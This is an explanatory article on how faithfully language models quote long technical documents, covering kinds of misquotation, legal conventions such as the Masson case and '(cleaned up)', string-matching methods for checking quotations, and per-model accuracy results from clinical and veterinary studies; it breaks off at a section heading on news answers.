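# How accurately language models quote long technical documents

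## What a faithful quotation is and how it can fail

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. People now use these programs to read long documents for them, such as clinical guidelines, contracts, audit reports and court judgments. The answers often include passages in quotation marks. Some of these passages match the document exactly, some differ from it by anything from one word to nearly every word, and some correspond to nothing in it.

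On 29 May 2025 the BBC asked Perplexity, an AI search assistant, why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", Perplexity quoted Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, as saying that its members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". According to the BBC article that Perplexity cited, Graham had said that they could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Only five of the twelve words quoted here from Perplexity's version are hers. Most of the replacements are near-synonyms, but "compensation" suggests money, while "mitigation" can be any softening of a cut, and the two sides of a pay dispute might well care about the difference. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes this example. Journalists from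 22 public broadcasters checked the answers of four assistants and found significant problems with the quotes in 12% of the answers that contained quotes.

### What a model reads and writes

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. At each step, it calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Unless a developer has added separate software to copy quotations, the model generates them the same way as the rest of the answer, and a single wrong token is enough to make a quotation inaccurate.

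The context window is the text that a model can read at once, measured in tokens. It holds the user's question, any document supplied with it, and the answer so far. When a document or collection is too long for the window, or too expensive to read whole, developers use retrieval, in which software selects some parts and gives the model only those. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, built such a system to answer clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. They divided each guideline into its sections and had a model write a summary of about 250 characters for each section. For every question, one model read the summaries and chose about four sections. A second model then answered from those sections alone, and had to attach a short passage, copied word for word from one of them, to each clinical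 claim. If the first model doesn't select the section that matters, the second cannot copy from it and can only guess at its wording.

### Why quotation marks commit the writer to more

A citation tells the reader where to look, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, it usually names something broad, such as a web page, a whole paper or a section of a guideline, and the reader still has to find the relevant passage. A summary gives the writer's reading of the source, and readers expect some loss. Quotation marks, by contrast, generally indicate that "the passage reproduces the speaker's words verbatim", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a libel case about altered quotations. Readers can then form their own conclusions, and test the author's, without relying on the author's description. A false quotation is worse than a loose summary because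 the reader takes it for the evidence itself and has less reason to check the source.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the broadcasters' study, adds that attributing exact words to someone carries legal liability and creates a much higher expectation of exactness than paraphrasing does. It says a quotation should contain "the exact words a person said, in the same order". For written documents, this standard needs an exception for changes that the writer marks with an ellipsis or brackets. A verbatim quotation is therefore a passage presented as the source's own words that matches the source apart from those marked changes.

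### The failures

An altered quotation comes from the source but has unmarked changes of wording. When asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Perplexity gave a quotation that ended with the claim that the criteria for membership "remain unmet". Its source, an article from the German broadcaster ZDF, reported the European Parliament as saying that the criteria "are not up for negotiation". This short rewrite turns a statement of principle into a finding against a country. If the whole passage is reworded but roughly keeps its meaning, it is a paraphrase presented as a quotation. Graham's sentence is an example, and would have been a tolerable paraphrase without its quotation marks.

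A fabricated quotation matches nothing in the source. The same answer about Birmingham attributed a sentence about measures to support affected employees to a city council spokesperson, but the BBC's evaluator could not find it in the cited article or anywhere else. The EBU writes only that such quotes "appear to be made up", since nobody can search everything a spokesperson has ever said. Checking a quotation against a single document is much easier.

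A misattributed quotation credits real words to the wrong source. ChatGPT attributed the phrase "balanced and fair", about Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States, to Volodymyr Zelensky. His economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it, and the cited source named her correctly. Long documents create many opportunities for this mistake. For example, a judgment may set out the losing side's argument over several pages, and a model could quote a sentence from those pages word for word but present it as the court's own view.

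Two further failures involve cutting. The first is joining separate fragments without an ellipsis. Suppose a guideline contains the words "Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin can achieve high-intensity LDL-C reductions and are preferred" for certain patients, and a model prints "Atorvastatin and rosuvastatin are preferred". Every printed word is in the source and in the right order, but the reader cannot tell that anything is missing. The loss is small in this example. It is larger in the second failure, cutting a qualification, which can make an excerpt misleading even when it is accurate to the letter. In *Masson*, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled an earlier case in which *Time* magazine had quoted a government commission's account of police brutality but left out the commission's warning that these were allegations from a civil complaint.

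The EBU toolkit sorts bad quotations into four categories: fabricated quotes, altered quotes, inaccurate or misleading attribution to a speaker, and inappropriate signposting. Misleading attribution includes descriptions that are true but leave out relevant information, as when Perplexity quoted a cousin of the American vice-president and called him a "commentator". In inappropriate signposting, the assistant reproduces a source's words without quotation marks, and the reader takes them for the assistant's own.

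These categories suit news, where most quotations are short remarks by a named person, but they fit long documents less well. A quotation counts as altered whether it swaps "a" for "the" or is completely reworded. The attribution category concerns speakers, so it doesn't include the right words credited to the wrong page or section. Joining two passages without marking the gap meets the toolkit's literal standard of exact words in the same order, though it would probably fall under the toolkit's definition of an altered quote. No quotation category covers misleading cuts. The closest match is the omission of material detail, which the toolkit lists under context. The categories also don't address changes that the writer has marked.

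It is also somewhat unclear what a quotation has to match. The toolkit compares it with the "source or ground truth", and these can differ. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau as denouncing a "stupid trade war", when his words were "It's a very stupid thing to do". Several news outlets had already reported him as calling the trade war stupid, which is probably where the phrase came from. If one of them had printed it in quotation marks, a model copying that article would have quoted it accurately while still misquoting Trudeau. For someone analysing a document, a quotation should match the document, even where the document misquotes someone else.

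### Changes that convention allows

Writers adjust quotations to fit their sentences, and conventions make those changes visible. The most detailed conventions are in the *Bluebook*, the citation guide that most American legal writers use. Metzler (2017) explains in *Cleaning Up Quotations* that its rules call for brackets around a changed letter or word and an ellipsis in place of omitted words. For example, a lawyer quoting "Persecution" in mid-sentence writes "[p]ersecution". For changes that neither device would show, such as an omitted footnote mark or added italics, the writer puts a note in parentheses after the citation.

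These conventions show the reader where a quotation has been changed, but not whether the change is fair. Metzler observes that the *Bluebook* has no rule against using an ellipsis to remove the word "not". A lawyer's duty of candour towards the court presumably covers that.

Brackets and nested quotation marks also accumulate when judges quote judges who were quoting other judges, because each adds another layer. In March 2017 Metzler proposed on Twitter that a single note, "(cleaned up)", replace them. A writer who uses it may remove internal quotation marks, brackets, ellipses, citations and footnote numbers, and may change capitals without brackets. The writer also vouches that the changes serve only readability and that the text is otherwise faithful. One of Metzler's examples goes from seventy words, including the citation, to fifty-one. By the end of March 2018 the phrase had appeared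 in more than 150 judicial opinions. The *Bluebook*'s editors ignored it in their 2020 edition, as *Cleaned Up Quoted Quotes and The Bluebook* recounts. In May 2025 they adopted a very similar note, "(citation modified)", which the Arizona State Law Journal describes as improper for any change of substance.

A model that drops a footnote number from the middle of a sentence is doing what lawyers do when they mark a quotation "(cleaned up)", and it would be pedantic to count that as misquotation. Zhang and colleagues accept differences in capitals, dashes, spacing and the guideline's own reference marks, as well as ellipses between fragments that stay in their original order. But a lawyer who writes "(cleaned up)" vouches for the text and has to answer to a judge. When a model makes such changes without marking them, somebody has to compare the quotation with the source to confirm that nothing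 else changed.

### A changed word and a changed meaning

*Masson* is the fullest judicial treatment of how much an unmarked change to a quotation matters. Jeffrey Masson was a psychoanalyst who had lost his post as projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him at length and published a two-part portrait in *The New Yorker* in December 1983, much of it presented as his own words. Masson sued for libel. Six passages reached the U.S. Supreme Court, and none of them appeared word for word in more than forty hours of tape. Malcolm maintained that she had not recorded some conversations. Because Masson was a public figure, he had to prove that she had published a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court therefore had to decide whether deliberately changing his words inside quotation marks was enough to meet that standard.

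Masson argued that any deliberate alteration of a quotation, except to correct grammar or syntax, counted as knowing falsity. The court of appeals had protected any altered quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what he had said. The Supreme Court rejected both positions and held that a deliberate alteration counts as knowing falsity only if it produces "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

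Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he chose his middle name because "it sounded better"; on the tape he said he "just liked it". The Court found this difference immaterial. She also quoted him as saying that two senior figures regarded him as "an intellectual gigolo", but on the tape he said he was "much too junior" for important analysts to be seen with. The Court thought a reasonable jury could find that difference material.

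The most instructive passage contained an unmarked cut. In Malcolm's version, a colleague, Kurt Eissler, begs Masson to do the honourable thing and keep quiet about his dismissal, and Masson comments that Eissler "had the wrong man". On the tape, Eissler also tells him that he will save face and might get his job back in a few years. Cutting those inducements makes Masson appear to have rejected an appeal to honour rather than an offer. The Court let this passage go to a jury as well.

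Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, thought the majority had asked the wrong question. For White the issue was whether Masson had spoken the words. On the facts assumed at that stage, Malcolm knew that he had not, and that was a knowing falsehood whatever it did to the meaning. A writer who cannot remember the exact words can always leave out the quotation marks. (Malcolm won in the end. According to the reference entry *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, the jury at a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but none of them reckless.)

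The disagreement leaves two tests, one of wording and one of meaning, and a quotation can pass either while failing the other. "It sounded better" keeps the speaker's meaning but changes the wording. The majority noted that the opposite can also happen, because an exact quotation taken out of context can distort what the speaker meant.

White's strictness about wording seems the better starting point for language models. The majority was lenient largely because speech is hard to turn into print: interviewers work from notes, speakers ramble, and somebody has to add the punctuation. A model with a written document in its context window has none of these difficulties. The majority's question still matters once a mismatch is found, because some mismatches are much more serious than others. Replacing "which" with "that" in a guideline is a minor error, but replacing "should" with "must", also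 a one-word change, alters the strength of a recommendation.

### Three problems that share a name

These tests need a source to compare the quotation with. The simplest case, and the main subject here, is a model quoting a document it has been given, whole or through retrieval. The words are in the context window, so the model could in principle copy them exactly, and anyone with the same document can check whether it did.

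Quoting from memory is different. A user may ask what a well-known report says without supplying it, and the model can then rely only on what it retained from training. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) warns that users in this position may assume the model consulted the source when it only generated the text. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a related kind of memory by showing models a quotation and asking who wrote it. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the right author for only about a quarter of nearly 8,000 quotations. This poor result concerns attribution, so it tells us little about how well a model copies from a text it has been given. With search assistants, it can be hard to tell whether the model is copying or quoting from memory. An answer like Perplexity's on Birmingham links to an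 article, but the reader cannot see how much of the article was in the context window when the model wrote the quotation.

The third problem is the invented bibliographic reference, which may not involve a quotation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) sorted the false references that several models produced and found that only 6.0% were complete fabrications. Most were distortions of real publications. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes such distortions, in which models recombine real surnames from a field into author lists that match no paper and write titles that nearly paraphrase existing ones. These distortions resemble a paraphrase in quotation marks, but they can be found by searching a library catalogue. That search won't catch a false quotation attributed to a real publication.

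In research on scholarly publishing, a "quotation error" is a claim that misrepresents the work it cites, whether or not the author quotes that work. The quotation error rates published in that literature therefore do not measure how often authors misquote. *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term in this sense and traces the division into major and minor errors back to 1987.

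## How a quotation is checked against its source

A quotation and a document are both strings of characters, so a short program can compare them without analyzing their meaning. The program can reject a faithful quotation (a false alarm) or accept a quotation with unmarked changes (a miss). Developers add tolerances to prevent false alarms, but most tolerances cause some misses.

### Finding the words and the text

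The program first has to extract the quotation from the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues, who tested fourteen models on their clinical guidelines, made this easy by telling each model to write every citation as a marker containing the guideline, the section and the copied words. The program then only has to split the marker into its parts. Quotations are harder to extract from ordinary prose because quotation marks also enclose titles and words used ironically, an apostrophe can look the same as a closing single quotation mark, and long quotations often appear as indented blocks without quotation marks.

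The program then needs the text that the quotation supposedly comes from. Zhang and colleagues search only the section that the model cited, so a sentence copied perfectly from one section but credited to another fails. A search of the whole guideline would accept that sentence despite the wrong citation. A program that searches the cited section first and then the rest of the document can distinguish misattributed quotations from misworded ones.

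The simplest test is whether the quotation is a substring of the source text, meaning that the same unbroken sequence of characters appears there. Unless the quotation is very short, a pass is close to conclusive. A failure is much less informative. danielsgriffin wrote a script called qChecker to test quotations that the model Claude had extracted from a PDF, and tried it on eight of them. The mismatches occurred because Claude had skipped citations in the middle of sentences and corrected "fine-turning" to "fine-tuning". Lawyers mark the first kind of change with "(cleaned up)". The second is strictly an alteration, though few readers would object to it.

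### Allowing for formatting and ellipses

If the exact test fails, the program normalises both texts and searches again. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, it first standardises characters that have more than one digital encoding, such as accented letters. It changes capitals to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and dashes with their plain keyboard equivalents, and reduces every run of spaces or line breaks to a single space. It also deletes the guideline's reference marks, list bullets and table markup, and removes any space this leaves before punctuation.

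Which differences count as formatting depends on the document. *SEER* (2025), a test in which models pick out the words in a transcript that show emotion, lower-cases the text and removes all punctuation before comparing. This suits speech, because the transcriber supplied the punctuation. In a clinical guideline, the same rule would treat "2.5 mg" and "25 mg" as identical and accept a tenfold error in a dose. Lower-casing can also hide a change in meaning in contracts, where a capital letter often marks a defined term such as "Services".

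Legal references need a different kind of normalisation, because lawyers write the same reference in several ways. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract the legal issues from Italian tax judgments. Their software converts the references in the judgment and in the model's output to standard identifiers, then deletes from the output any reference that it cannot find in the judgment.

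The third tier of Zhang and colleagues' procedure is for quotations that contain an ellipsis. The program splits the quotation at the ellipsis and checks that each fragment occurs in the cited section, in the original order. It ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, and at least two fragments must remain. A quotation that passes as exact, normalised or elided counts as verbatim. The verbatim compliance rate is the number of citations that pass divided by the number the model wrote.

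None of these tiers covers brackets. A quotation from a judgment that begins "[T]he" follows legal convention, but that string doesn't appear in the judgment, so the test wrongly flags the quotation as inaccurate. One remedy is to treat the bracketed word as a gap and search for the words around it.

### Measuring a near miss

Quotations that fail all these tests range from slightly altered to completely invented. Approximate matching finds the source passage that most resembles the quotation and scores the resemblance. Three measures are common, and each can count characters or words. The definitions below use words. Let q be the quotation and s the source passage, and let |q| and |s| be their lengths in words.

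The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or replace to turn q into s. A program computes it by filling in a table. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of q and the first j words of s. Then D(i, 0) = i, D(0, j) = j, and every other entry follows from its neighbours:

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c }

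Here c is 0 if word i of q is the same as word j of s, and 1 if it is not. The last entry is the distance between the whole texts, and dividing by the length of the longer one gives a score between 0 and 1:

edit similarity = 1 − D(|q|, |s|) / max(|q|, |s|)

The longest common subsequence is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length, L, comes from a similar table that starts from zeros. L(i, j) is L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if the two words are the same, and otherwise the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). The usual score is:

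subsequence ratio = 2 × L(|q|, |s|) / (|q| + |s|)

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The overlap is the share of the quotation's runs that also occur in the source:

n-gram overlap = (runs of n words in q that occur in s) / (|q| − n + 1)

### One sentence and four quotations

Suppose that a guideline contains this invented sentence of twenty words:

> Older patients should not take both drugs even at “low” doses unless the clinic’s pharmacist checks potassium every 2–4 weeks.

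One model copies the source sentence exactly. Another changes only the formatting, using a lowercase "o" at the start, straight quotation marks and apostrophe, and a hyphen in "2-4". A third replaces "even at “low” doses" with an ellipsis. The fourth leaves out "not". The table compares each quotation with the source sentence before any normalisation. Words are counted by splitting the text at spaces, and the ellipsis does not count as a word.

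| Quotation | Tier passed | Edit distance | Edit similarity | Subsequence ratio | Four-word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | exact | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 17/17 = 1.00 |
| Reformatted | normalised | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6/17 = 0.35 |
| Elided | elided | 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| "Not" dropped | none | 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 13/16 = 0.81 |

The quotation that reverses the advice scores highest of the three inexact ones on every measure. An edit similarity threshold of 0.90 accepts it and rejects the two harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 accepts all three, so no threshold accepts the harmless quotations and rejects the dangerous one. Measuring similarity by characters hardly helps. Dropping "not" and its space removes four of the sentence's 126 characters, for a similarity of 0.968, and the reformatting changes five, for 0.960.

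Normalising the text first is worthwhile because it raises the reformatted quotation's score to 1.00. The elided quotation stays at 0.80 and the one without "not" at 0.95. Changing "should" to "must" would also give an edit similarity of 0.95. The scores depend on how many words change, regardless of how the changes affect the meaning, and a single change lowers the score less in a longer quotation. Dropping "not" from a hundred-word passage leaves a similarity of 0.99.

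In a short quotation, replacing a word or two can lower the similarity score sharply even when the meaning barely changes. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested legal citation checkers on false quotations, which they made by replacing one or two words with near-synonyms. In one ten-word example, "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions". Two changed words out of ten give a similarity of 0.80, far below the score for dropping "not" from the longer sentence.

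The three tiers of Zhang and colleagues sort all four quotations correctly, but the ellipsis rule has weaknesses. "Older patients … take both drugs even at “low” doses" passes because both fragments are genuine and in order. "Older patients … must … take both drugs even at “low” doses" also passes, although the source doesn't contain "must", because the program ignores fragments as short as four letters. The minimum length presumably exists because tiny fragments occur almost everywhere and prove little, but it lets a model insert short words that change a recommendation. Rejecting any quotation with a fragment that short would be safer, but would cause some false alarms.

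### Where developers set the threshold

Approximate matching still has uses, and some developers accept its scores as proof that a model copied correctly. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) covers tasks in which a model must select passages from a source. Because models sometimes alter the passages slightly, it allows an edit distance of up to 15% of the output's length, with a maximum of ten tokens. If several places in the source qualify, the program takes the closest, and if none does, it discards the passage. Counted in words, the version without "not" is allowed 2.85 edits and differs from the source by only one, so it would pass. A long passage could differ by ten tokens and still pass.

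Few developers have measured how the threshold affects the two kinds of error. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) did so for titles of cited works, which are a simpler case than quotations. It compared manual checks of 115 citations with fuzzy matching at three thresholds. At 80%, the program accepted 24 invented citations and rejected one genuine one. At 90%, it accepted eight and rejected three, and its accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.90. At 95%, it accepted even fewer invented citations but recognised only 82.4% of the genuine ones, and its accuracy did not improve. The paper adopted 90% and advised others to find their own best value. This advice matters for quotations because a threshold that works for titles would accept the guideline sentence without its "not".

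A better use of approximate matching is to find the source passage and then examine how the quotation differs from it. danielsgriffin's script prints the best match with the differing characters in colour, so a person can see whether a footnote number or a "not" is missing. A program could do part of this check automatically by rejecting any quotation in which a negation, a number, a unit or a word such as "must" has changed, whatever the overall match score.

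A second language model can also judge the passage a search has found. McCammon (2025), in *TimeStampEval*, looked for quotations from the written record of the U.S. Congress in automatic transcripts of the speeches, whose wording often differs from the record. Using fuzzy matching to narrow the candidates, then giving a model only those short snippets, improved accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and cut the cost of each correct answer by 87–96%. McCammon advises against using a language model for quotations that match word for word.

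The legal test supports this advice. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and a database of cases, and it caught 95.2% of the quotations with swapped synonyms. A substring test would have caught all of them if it had the text of the judgment. Across all types of citation error, GPT-5 found 84.4%, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that are right, was only 55.0%. Together, these figures imply that roughly three in five of its warnings were false alarms.

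### Two looser tests

*OpenNovelty*, a 2026 paper by Zhang, Tan and colleagues (a different group from the guideline researchers), describes a system that looks for earlier work anticipating the claims of a new scientific paper. Zhang and Tan's team ran it on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. When the system's language model classifies an earlier paper as undermining a claim, it must supply verbatim quotations from both papers. A matching program then checks the quotations, and if none passes, the software changes the verdict to "cannot refute".

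The matcher splits the quotation and the paper into words, lower-cases them and removes punctuation at the edges of each word. It aligns the two with SequenceMatcher, a standard tool in the Python programming language, which scores similarity as 2M/T. M is the number of matching words and T the total number in both texts. This has the same form as the subsequence ratio, but SequenceMatcher looks for the longest unbroken match first, so it can count fewer words. The matcher works on pieces of the quotation called anchors, each at least 20 characters long, and an anchor counts as matched if at least 60% of its words match. The confidence score is then:

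confidence = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × h

Here c is the average coverage of the matched anchors, meaning the share of their words that match, and h is the fraction of all anchors that matched. If two consecutive matched anchors lie more than 300 words apart in the paper, the program halves the result. A quotation passes if its confidence exceeds 0.6.

This check is lenient. If every anchor only just reaches 60%, the confidence is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72, and the quotation passes with two words in five unmatched. Because c leaves out the anchors that failed, a quotation with one perfect anchor and four invented ones also passes, with a score of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. If the guideline sentence is treated as a single anchor, the version without "not" scores at least 0.89, even if only its longest unbroken match, sixteen words, is counted. The rule about distance is stricter. It halves the score to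 at most 0.5, so two genuine passages from distant pages always fail, even when the model has marked the gap with an ellipsis.

A pass therefore establishes that the paper contains something similar to at least part of the quotation. This helps a reviewer find the passage and read it, but it falls well short of the verbatim evidence that the system asks its model for. Zhang, Tan and colleagues describe the check as a safeguard against false accusations that a paper isn't new. An exact test, though, would reject claims that contain double quotation marks in the original, because the model's instructions conflict. When it extracts a paper's claims, it has to copy the wording exactly, but it also has to omit double quotation marks or replace them with single ones, because they can break the data format.

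The check in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'* (Cameron, 2026) is looser still. Cameron used several language models to find allusions to the King James Bible in Cormac McCarthy's novels. To verify the biblical quotations that the models supplied, a program searched the full text of that Bible for four-word fragments of each quotation. Cameron doesn't say how many fragments must be found. If one is enough, the guideline sentence without "not" would pass, since thirteen of its sixteen four-word fragments match the original. An invented verse that began "And it came to pass" would also pass, because that phrase occurs throughout the King James Bible. The check would catch a wholly invented verse as long as it contained no stock phrases. Because the program searches the whole Bible, it also can't show whether the words come from the verse the model cited.

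### Five million quotations

Strict matching can also go wrong when the program searches the wrong text. Wang (2026) describes a large example in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*. A language model read Chinese-language encyclopedia entries on about 410,000 tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets, and recorded traits such as adult size and cold tolerance. For nearly every trait, it also copied a short passage as evidence. Wang then used a database function to test whether each quotation was an exact substring of the entry for that species. Of the 5,427,588 quotations, 4,891,357 (90.12%) passed.

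The other 536,231 quotations are not all misquotations, because Wang searched only the seven prose sections of each entry. About 246,000 quotations came from a separate set of fields called the quick card, which holds facts such as a species' status under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. These quotations could fail even if they matched the quick card exactly. Only 20.20% of quotations for the CITES status trait passed, and that trait accounts for 198,840 of the failures, or 37.1%. Without it, the overall pass rate rises to 93.49%.

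The second cause is the format in which the database stores its entries. JSON encloses each piece of text in double quotation marks, and it puts a backslash before any quotation mark inside the text to show that the text doesn't end there. If the guideline sentence had straight quotation marks, the database would store part of it as `at \"low\" doses`. A search for `at "low" doses` would find nothing, because the stored version has two added backslashes. Converting the entry back to ordinary text before searching would have prevented these false alarms.

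Wang did not count how many failures the backslashes caused. Even if every quick-card quotation failed, about 290,000 failures would remain, and the rate without the quick card would be about 94.4%. Some of the remaining failures must come from backslashes and some may be real misquotations, but the published figures don't show how many there are of each.

Before storing a trait, the pipeline tested whether the trait's quotation was an exact substring of the entry, and discarded the trait if it wasn't. By this description, every stored quotation had passed a substring test, yet nearly 10% failed the later one. A quotation from the quick card would probably have failed a search of the seven prose sections, so the first test probably searched a larger text. The 90.12% pass rate therefore partly reflects the difference between the two searches, and it leaves out the quotations that the first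 test removed. The pipeline discarded 1,025,226 traits at that stage and admitted 5,745,167, so about 15% of the traits had evidence that failed the first test.

Wang calls 90.12% a conservative lower bound. That would be fair if the test's only errors were rejecting genuine quotations, but it can also accept false ones. The quotations average 17 characters, and the shortest may well match something by chance. The program also searches all seven sections, so it doesn't detect when the model has named the wrong one.

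### What a match establishes

An exact match shows that the words occur in the text the program searched. It does not verify the text itself, and in Wang's case another language model had written the encyclopedia entries. A normalised match shows the same apart from the differences the rule removes, so the rule has to suit the document. An elided match shows that the longer fragments are genuine and in order, but the omitted words may include a "not". A high similarity score shows only that the source contains a passage much like the quotation, and a shared four-word fragment may be just a common phrase. A failed match is a reason to check the differences and the text the program searched before calling the quotation false.

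Published rates depend heavily on these choices. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, had a verbatim compliance rate of 69.0%, but only 44.8% of its citations matched character for character. Nearly all the others that passed did so only after normalisation. The rate for Wang's pipeline is about 85% if the count includes the discarded traits, 90.12% for all the stored quotations, and 93.49% without CITES status. Two studies could therefore report the same rate for models that copy very differently, or different rates for the same answers. To compare rates, a reader needs to know which differences the rule ignored, which text the program searched, and whether an earlier filter had already removed the failures.

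## How often current models misquote

The guideline study by Zhang and colleagues, from September 2026, compared fourteen models under identical conditions. The researchers took 74 subsections of the four guidelines and had a model write three questions about each: one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one about how to discuss the options with a patient. Every model answered all 222 questions from the same retrieved sections. The prompt told the models to write two or three short sentences with a short quotation after each claim. The models wrote the quotations themselves, and no software corrected them.

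The models wrote 10,512 quotations in all, and each rate below is a share of one model's quotations. The compliance column includes normalised and elided matches as well as exact ones.

| Model | Quotations | Exact match (%) | Verbatim compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,065 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 682 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 702 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 717 | 93.0 | 99.2 |
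| GPT-5 mini | 673 | 96.7 | 99.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 845 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 715 | 96.9 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 724 | 94.6 | 98.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 807 | 90.0 | 97.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 960 | 94.3 | 97.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 676 | 88.5 | 94.5 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 713 | 61.7 | 78.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 783 | 44.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 450 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The percentages work out to about 666 failed quotations, about 546 of them from the bottom three models. Size cannot fully explain these failures, although Zhang and colleagues call the three models lightweight. GPT-5 mini quoted more accurately than the larger GPT-5.4, and Google's two Flash models, also built to be fast and cheap, came at or near the top. A lack of reasoning before the answer cannot explain the failures either. GPT-4.1 mini is the only one of the fourteen models that cannot reason in this way, but Claude Haiku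 4.5 was hardly more accurate with up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning. The three weakest models also failed to follow other parts of the prompt. GLM-4.7 Flash sometimes gave no citations, and GPT-4.1 mini tended to group its citations at the end of the answer. Some of their misquotation may therefore come from poor instruction-following rather than an inability to copy.

Zhang and colleagues describe their setting as close to the best case. They wrote each question from a passage in the guidelines, and the retrieved sections included the one containing that passage about 92% of the time. The models read clean plain text and quoted roughly a sentence at a time, with average quotation lengths ranging from 108 characters for GPT-5.4 mini to 208 for GPT-4.1 mini.

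The wording of the request also affected how accurately some models quoted. In a second experiment, the prompt asked for a passage that supported every point of the claim instead of a short passage, and quotations were about 27% longer on average. The researchers report that compliance stayed largely unchanged, which is accurate for most of the fourteen models. But the share of GPT-5 mini's claims with at least one passing quotation fell from 99.1% to 94.7%, almost entirely because more quotations failed the check.

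### What the failed quotations contain

A compliance rate counts a quotation with one wrong word and a wholly invented one as the same failure. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two. The paper mainly presents a method for scoring how well the excerpts in a veterinary answer support the answer's claims, but it first audits the excerpts themselves.

One study took real queries to a commercial question-answering system for vets and reduced them to 67. For each query, a search supplied up to ten articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Six models then wrote long answers, citing each claim with one or more excerpts and giving the source and line numbers for each excerpt. The 402 answers contained an average of 31.5 excerpts each, and the excerpts averaged 128 characters. A program looked for each excerpt on the cited lines, then elsewhere in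 the source, and then in pieces if the excerpt contained an ellipsis.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, sorted the excerpts the program could not match into three groups. "Formatting" meant the words were in the source but were presented differently. "Paraphrase" meant a faithful rewording of part of the source. "Hallucination" meant the quoting model had invented all or part of the excerpt, so this category is a little wider than fabricated quotation in the sense used here.

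To test Gemini's sorting, the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen cases by hand, and Gemini's labels matched theirs on 89. According to counts derived from the published precision and recall, Gemini correctly labelled 16 of the 19 invented excerpts and wrongly labelled two others as invented. It labelled 50 excerpts as paraphrases, and 42 of them were. Most of its mistakes therefore came from labelling other excerpts as paraphrases, largely ones with only harmless formatting differences. This accuracy is good enough to distinguish a model that often invents excerpts from one that rarely does, but not to rank two models half a point apart.

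The next table gives the results as percentages of each model's excerpts. The last two columns are differences between published totals.

| Model | Excerpts | Exact, on cited lines | Exact, elided or reformatted | Paraphrased | Invented, in whole or part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,106 | 93.3 | 98.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,983 | 88.5 | 96.6 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,478 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
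| Qwen 3.5 397B | 2,378 | 84.4 | 93.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1,590 | 71.4 | 91.0 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2,118 | 41.5 | 62.1 | 23.4 | 14.5 |

The first five models rarely invent an excerpt outright. When their excerpts are not exact, the usual reason is formatting, an ellipsis or a rewording that keeps the meaning. A vet who relied on one of these paraphrases would seldom be misled about the medicine, but anyone who copied it into a report as the article's own words would be misquoting it. By contrast, Mistral Small 4 averages about 32 excerpts per answer, of which about seven are paraphrases in quotation marks and between four and five are invented.

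Gemini 3.1 Pro came first when it graded every model's excerpts, including its own, but it also led on exact matches, which no model judged. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.3% on the test that allowed ellipses and 88.5% on the exact one, although the looser test should accept at least as much. Differences of about a point therefore deserve little weight.

The audit also found quotations that the models had copied correctly but attributed to the wrong lines. When the program searched the whole cited article instead of only the cited lines, DeepSeek's exact matches rose from 71.4% to 77.0% and Mistral's from 41.5% to 49.7%.

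### Quotations in news answers

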